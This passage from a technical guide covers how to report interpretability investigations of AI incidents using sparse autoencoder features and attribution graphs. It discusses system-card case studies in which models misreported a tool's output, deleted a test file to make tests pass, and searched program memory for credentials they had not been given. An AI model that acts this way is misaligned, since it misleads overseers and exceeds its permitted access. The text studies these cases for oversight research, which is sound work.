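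| Method | What it requires | What it lacks compared with named features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of a suspected cause | Causes that nobody suspected |
| Difference of means | Two sets of inputs | A single concept, since the direction mixes everything that differs |
| Patching whole activations | A matched input | A name for the information |
| Activation verbalizer | A trained second model | A fixed list of features that others can check |
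| Tests on behaviour | Permission to rerun the model | Any view of the model's internal state |

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a finding about features only if the report gives figures showing how much the search could have missed. The example entries below describe an invented case in which a coding agent deleted a directory and the investigator looked for signs of sabotage.

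| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | JumpReLU SAE with 65,536 features, residual stream after layer 20 |
| Training data | Web text and public conversations, no agent sessions |
| Error at the decisive tokens | Mean normalized error of 0.41 on the 20 tokens before the command, 97th percentile of 400 ordinary commands |
| L0 | 88 on these tokens, compared with a usual value of 91 |
| Attribution graph | Replacement score of 0.35, compared with 0.55 for ordinary commands |
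| Swap test | The error vector accounts for 70% of the gap to a matched input and the features for 25% |
| Chance of detection | The search found 6 of 24 planted causes and reported a cause in 1 of 20 sessions without one |
| Other attempts | Two other SAEs for the same layer, with the same result |

The report should also include the formula for the error, a description of the reference set, the matched input and the choices the investigator made after seeing the results. It should state which tests the investigator couldn't run, because without a swap test, for example, it is unclear whether the error mattered at all.

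The conclusion should name the layer, the tokens and the cause that the search covered. It should also be no stronger than the estimated chance of detection allows. This finding claims too much:

> We examined the model's internal state before the deletion and found no intention to sabotage the user. The deletion was an honest mistake.

The investigator examined a list of features at one layer, not the model's internal state. The swap test places most of the cause outside that list. No test supports the second sentence, because even strong evidence against sabotage wouldn't show what the cause was. A sound finding from the same evidence could be:

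> We found no active feature related to sabotage at layer 20 on the 20 tokens before the command. This is only weak evidence against sabotage, because our search found just 6 of the 24 causes we had planted. A prior probability of 50% for sabotage would fall only to about 44%. The part of the activation that our dictionary doesn't explain accounts for about 70% of the difference between this session and a similar one without a deletion. We don't know what that part represents.

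The 44% follows from a success rate of 25% and a false-find rate of 5%. The wording would matter just as much if the search had found something. An active feature labelled "sabotage" may mean only that the model was reading about sabotage, so the report should also give the result of turning the feature off.

### Disclosure in system cards

Developers publish system cards to describe a new model and its safety tests, and some now include investigations with SAE features. Two of Anthropic's cards from 2026 do not give the reconstruction error for the transcripts that the researchers analysed with features.

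Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an SAE trained on one snapshot from the model's later training. It reports that reconstruction error and sparsity "remained stable" on other snapshots, but doesn't give the values or mention a check on individual transcripts. This supports using one dictionary on several versions of the model, but doesn't show how well the dictionary works on unusual text.

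In one of its case studies, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. The researchers suspected a deliberate lie because features related to deception were active. An attribution graph suggested a more harmless cause, which was that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and reported that result instead of the tool's output. The deception features were active only after the model had misreported the output, which suggests that it registered the discrepancy at that point. The case study doesn't give a replacement score or the error nodes' share of the influence, so readers can't tell how much of the influence the graph traced.

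Anthropic used features much more widely for Claude Mythos Preview, flagging training transcripts on which a feature for a worrying concept, such as deception, activated above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. An investigator could apply a similar threshold to reconstruction error, but Anthropic's analysis includes neither reconstruction error nor L0.

The same card also contains a null result. The model had to make five tests pass without changing any test files, and it deleted a file of tests that its solution had broken. On about 10% of the tokens, the activation verbalizer described thoughts about how a grader would judge the work, but the researchers found no SAE feature for this. They trusted the verbalizer and suspected that their SAE was at fault, perhaps because it was too small to have learned the feature. This is reasonable, because the lack of a feature doesn't show that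 the model had no such thoughts. They could have checked their suspicion by looking at the error percentile on those tokens or by running a test with a planted mention of a grader.

Anthropic is also careful in interpreting active features. In another session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials that it hadn't received. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, but the researchers concluded only that the model represented the actions as risky, not that it knew they were wrong. Strengthening the unsafe code feature made the model more likely to refuse, and weakening it made the model solve the task by ordinary means, so both changes reduced the search for credentials. Reporting only one of these results would have made the feature's role look much simpler.
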